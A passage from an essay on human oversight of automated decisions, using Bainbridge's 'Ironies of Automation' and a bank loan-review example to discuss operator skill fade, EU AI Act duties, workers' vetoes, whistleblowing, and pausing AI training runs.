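That may be difficult for someone who no longer decides loans herself. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over if it goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. Skills like this fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may perform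 like a beginner. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned how.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Reading loan applications is more varied than watching a dial, so reviewers may stay attentive longer, but they will find fewer errors as the system improves.

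Her remedies cost money. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She notes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice in normal work. At the bank, the reviewer could decide some of her 40 applications before seeing the system's answer. This would maintain her skill and prevent the system from influencing her judgement. A bank trying to save money would be tempted to cut this practice first, since nothing would go wrong for a while.

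Workers sometimes want this practice more than their managers do. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual control. She thought this showed how much the operators valued their skill. The managers presumably saw it as indiscipline, but those operators would have been better prepared for an emergency than people who never touched the controls.

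Bainbridge raises a harder objection that practice doesn't answer. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it is unclear why a person who disagrees with it should prevail. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". At the bank, the facts can't always settle a disagreement, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The bank could test some refusals by lending to a few of those applicants anyway, but it would have to accept some losses.

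She also explains that when people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods they can understand and work at a speed they can match, even if another way is more efficient. A firm facing cheaper rivals will be reluctant to accept these limits alone. A rule binding all firms could impose them for loan decisions, where a day's delay does little harm. Imposing them on AI systems that write software or do research on an enormous scale would be much harder, because slowing those systems to human speed would remove most of their value. For such systems, the doubt Kulveit and colleagues raise about whether oversight can work is stronger than the argument from competition.

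### Workers' interests and public safety

Workers who have a veto may use it to protect jobs. Once the bank's system has improved, most of the reviewers on the team will be doing work that is no longer worth its cost, and their union will have a strong reason to describe that work as essential for safety. The dockworkers' complaint about the automatic gate at Mobile was about union members losing work, and they could have made it even if the gate was safe. They were entitled to defend their jobs, but doing so doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

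Workers can also gain from risky deployment. Loan reviewers might receive a bonus when the bank lends more, and many of the OpenAI employees who helped bring back Sam Altman owned shares in the company. These workers may want less oversight than the public does.

Applicants lose most from a bad decision, but they don't vote for the works council. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, describes researcher Ben Green's proposal to rely less on individual overseers. An institution that wanted to use an AI system would have to justify and evaluate it, then submit it to democratic review. This would give people outside the workplace a say, but it suits public agencies better than private banks, which make many small changes to their systems and would not want to seek public approval for each one.

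The AI Act contains a weaker version. Public bodies and some private firms, including lenders that use AI to assess credit, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it, and describe how humans will oversee it. They must send the results to the authorities, but they don't need approval from the people affected. This duty also starts in December 2027 for uses such as credit.

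Still, workers see a system's mistakes every day, while inspectors visit rarely. Under Swedish law, a safety representative, who the local union normally appoints, can stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to employees. The work stays stopped only until the public inspectorate decides, so the representative can act quickly but can't prolong a stop merely because the union wants better pay. A similar rule for AI would need to cover danger to customers and the public, which the Swedish law does not. Inspectors would also need to understand AI well enough to decide quickly, or a mistaken stop could last for weeks.

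### Decisions inside AI companies

The bank's reviewers can overrule a decision about a loan, but they have no say in how an AI company trains the model the system uses. They can report faults, which the company may correct, but the company still decides which data to use, which behaviour to reward, and whether to train a more powerful successor. If it uses a new model only for its own research, its customers' staff won't see it.

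An AI company's employees are the workers best placed to object. The AI Office's reporting tool covers companies that develop general-purpose models, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka. An engineer could use it to report that such a company had not adequately protected a powerful model against theft. But Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the law protects someone who reports a danger that arises only from a company's internal use of AI. Breaches involving defence procurement fall outside the rules, and so do most employees of American companies who work in the United States under American contracts.

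Researchers could use the leverage they have now to bargain for the right to pause a training run until an outside body has examined it, much as Swedish safety representatives can halt dangerous work. This right would help most if several leading companies agreed to it together, since a company that paused alone could fall behind its rivals.
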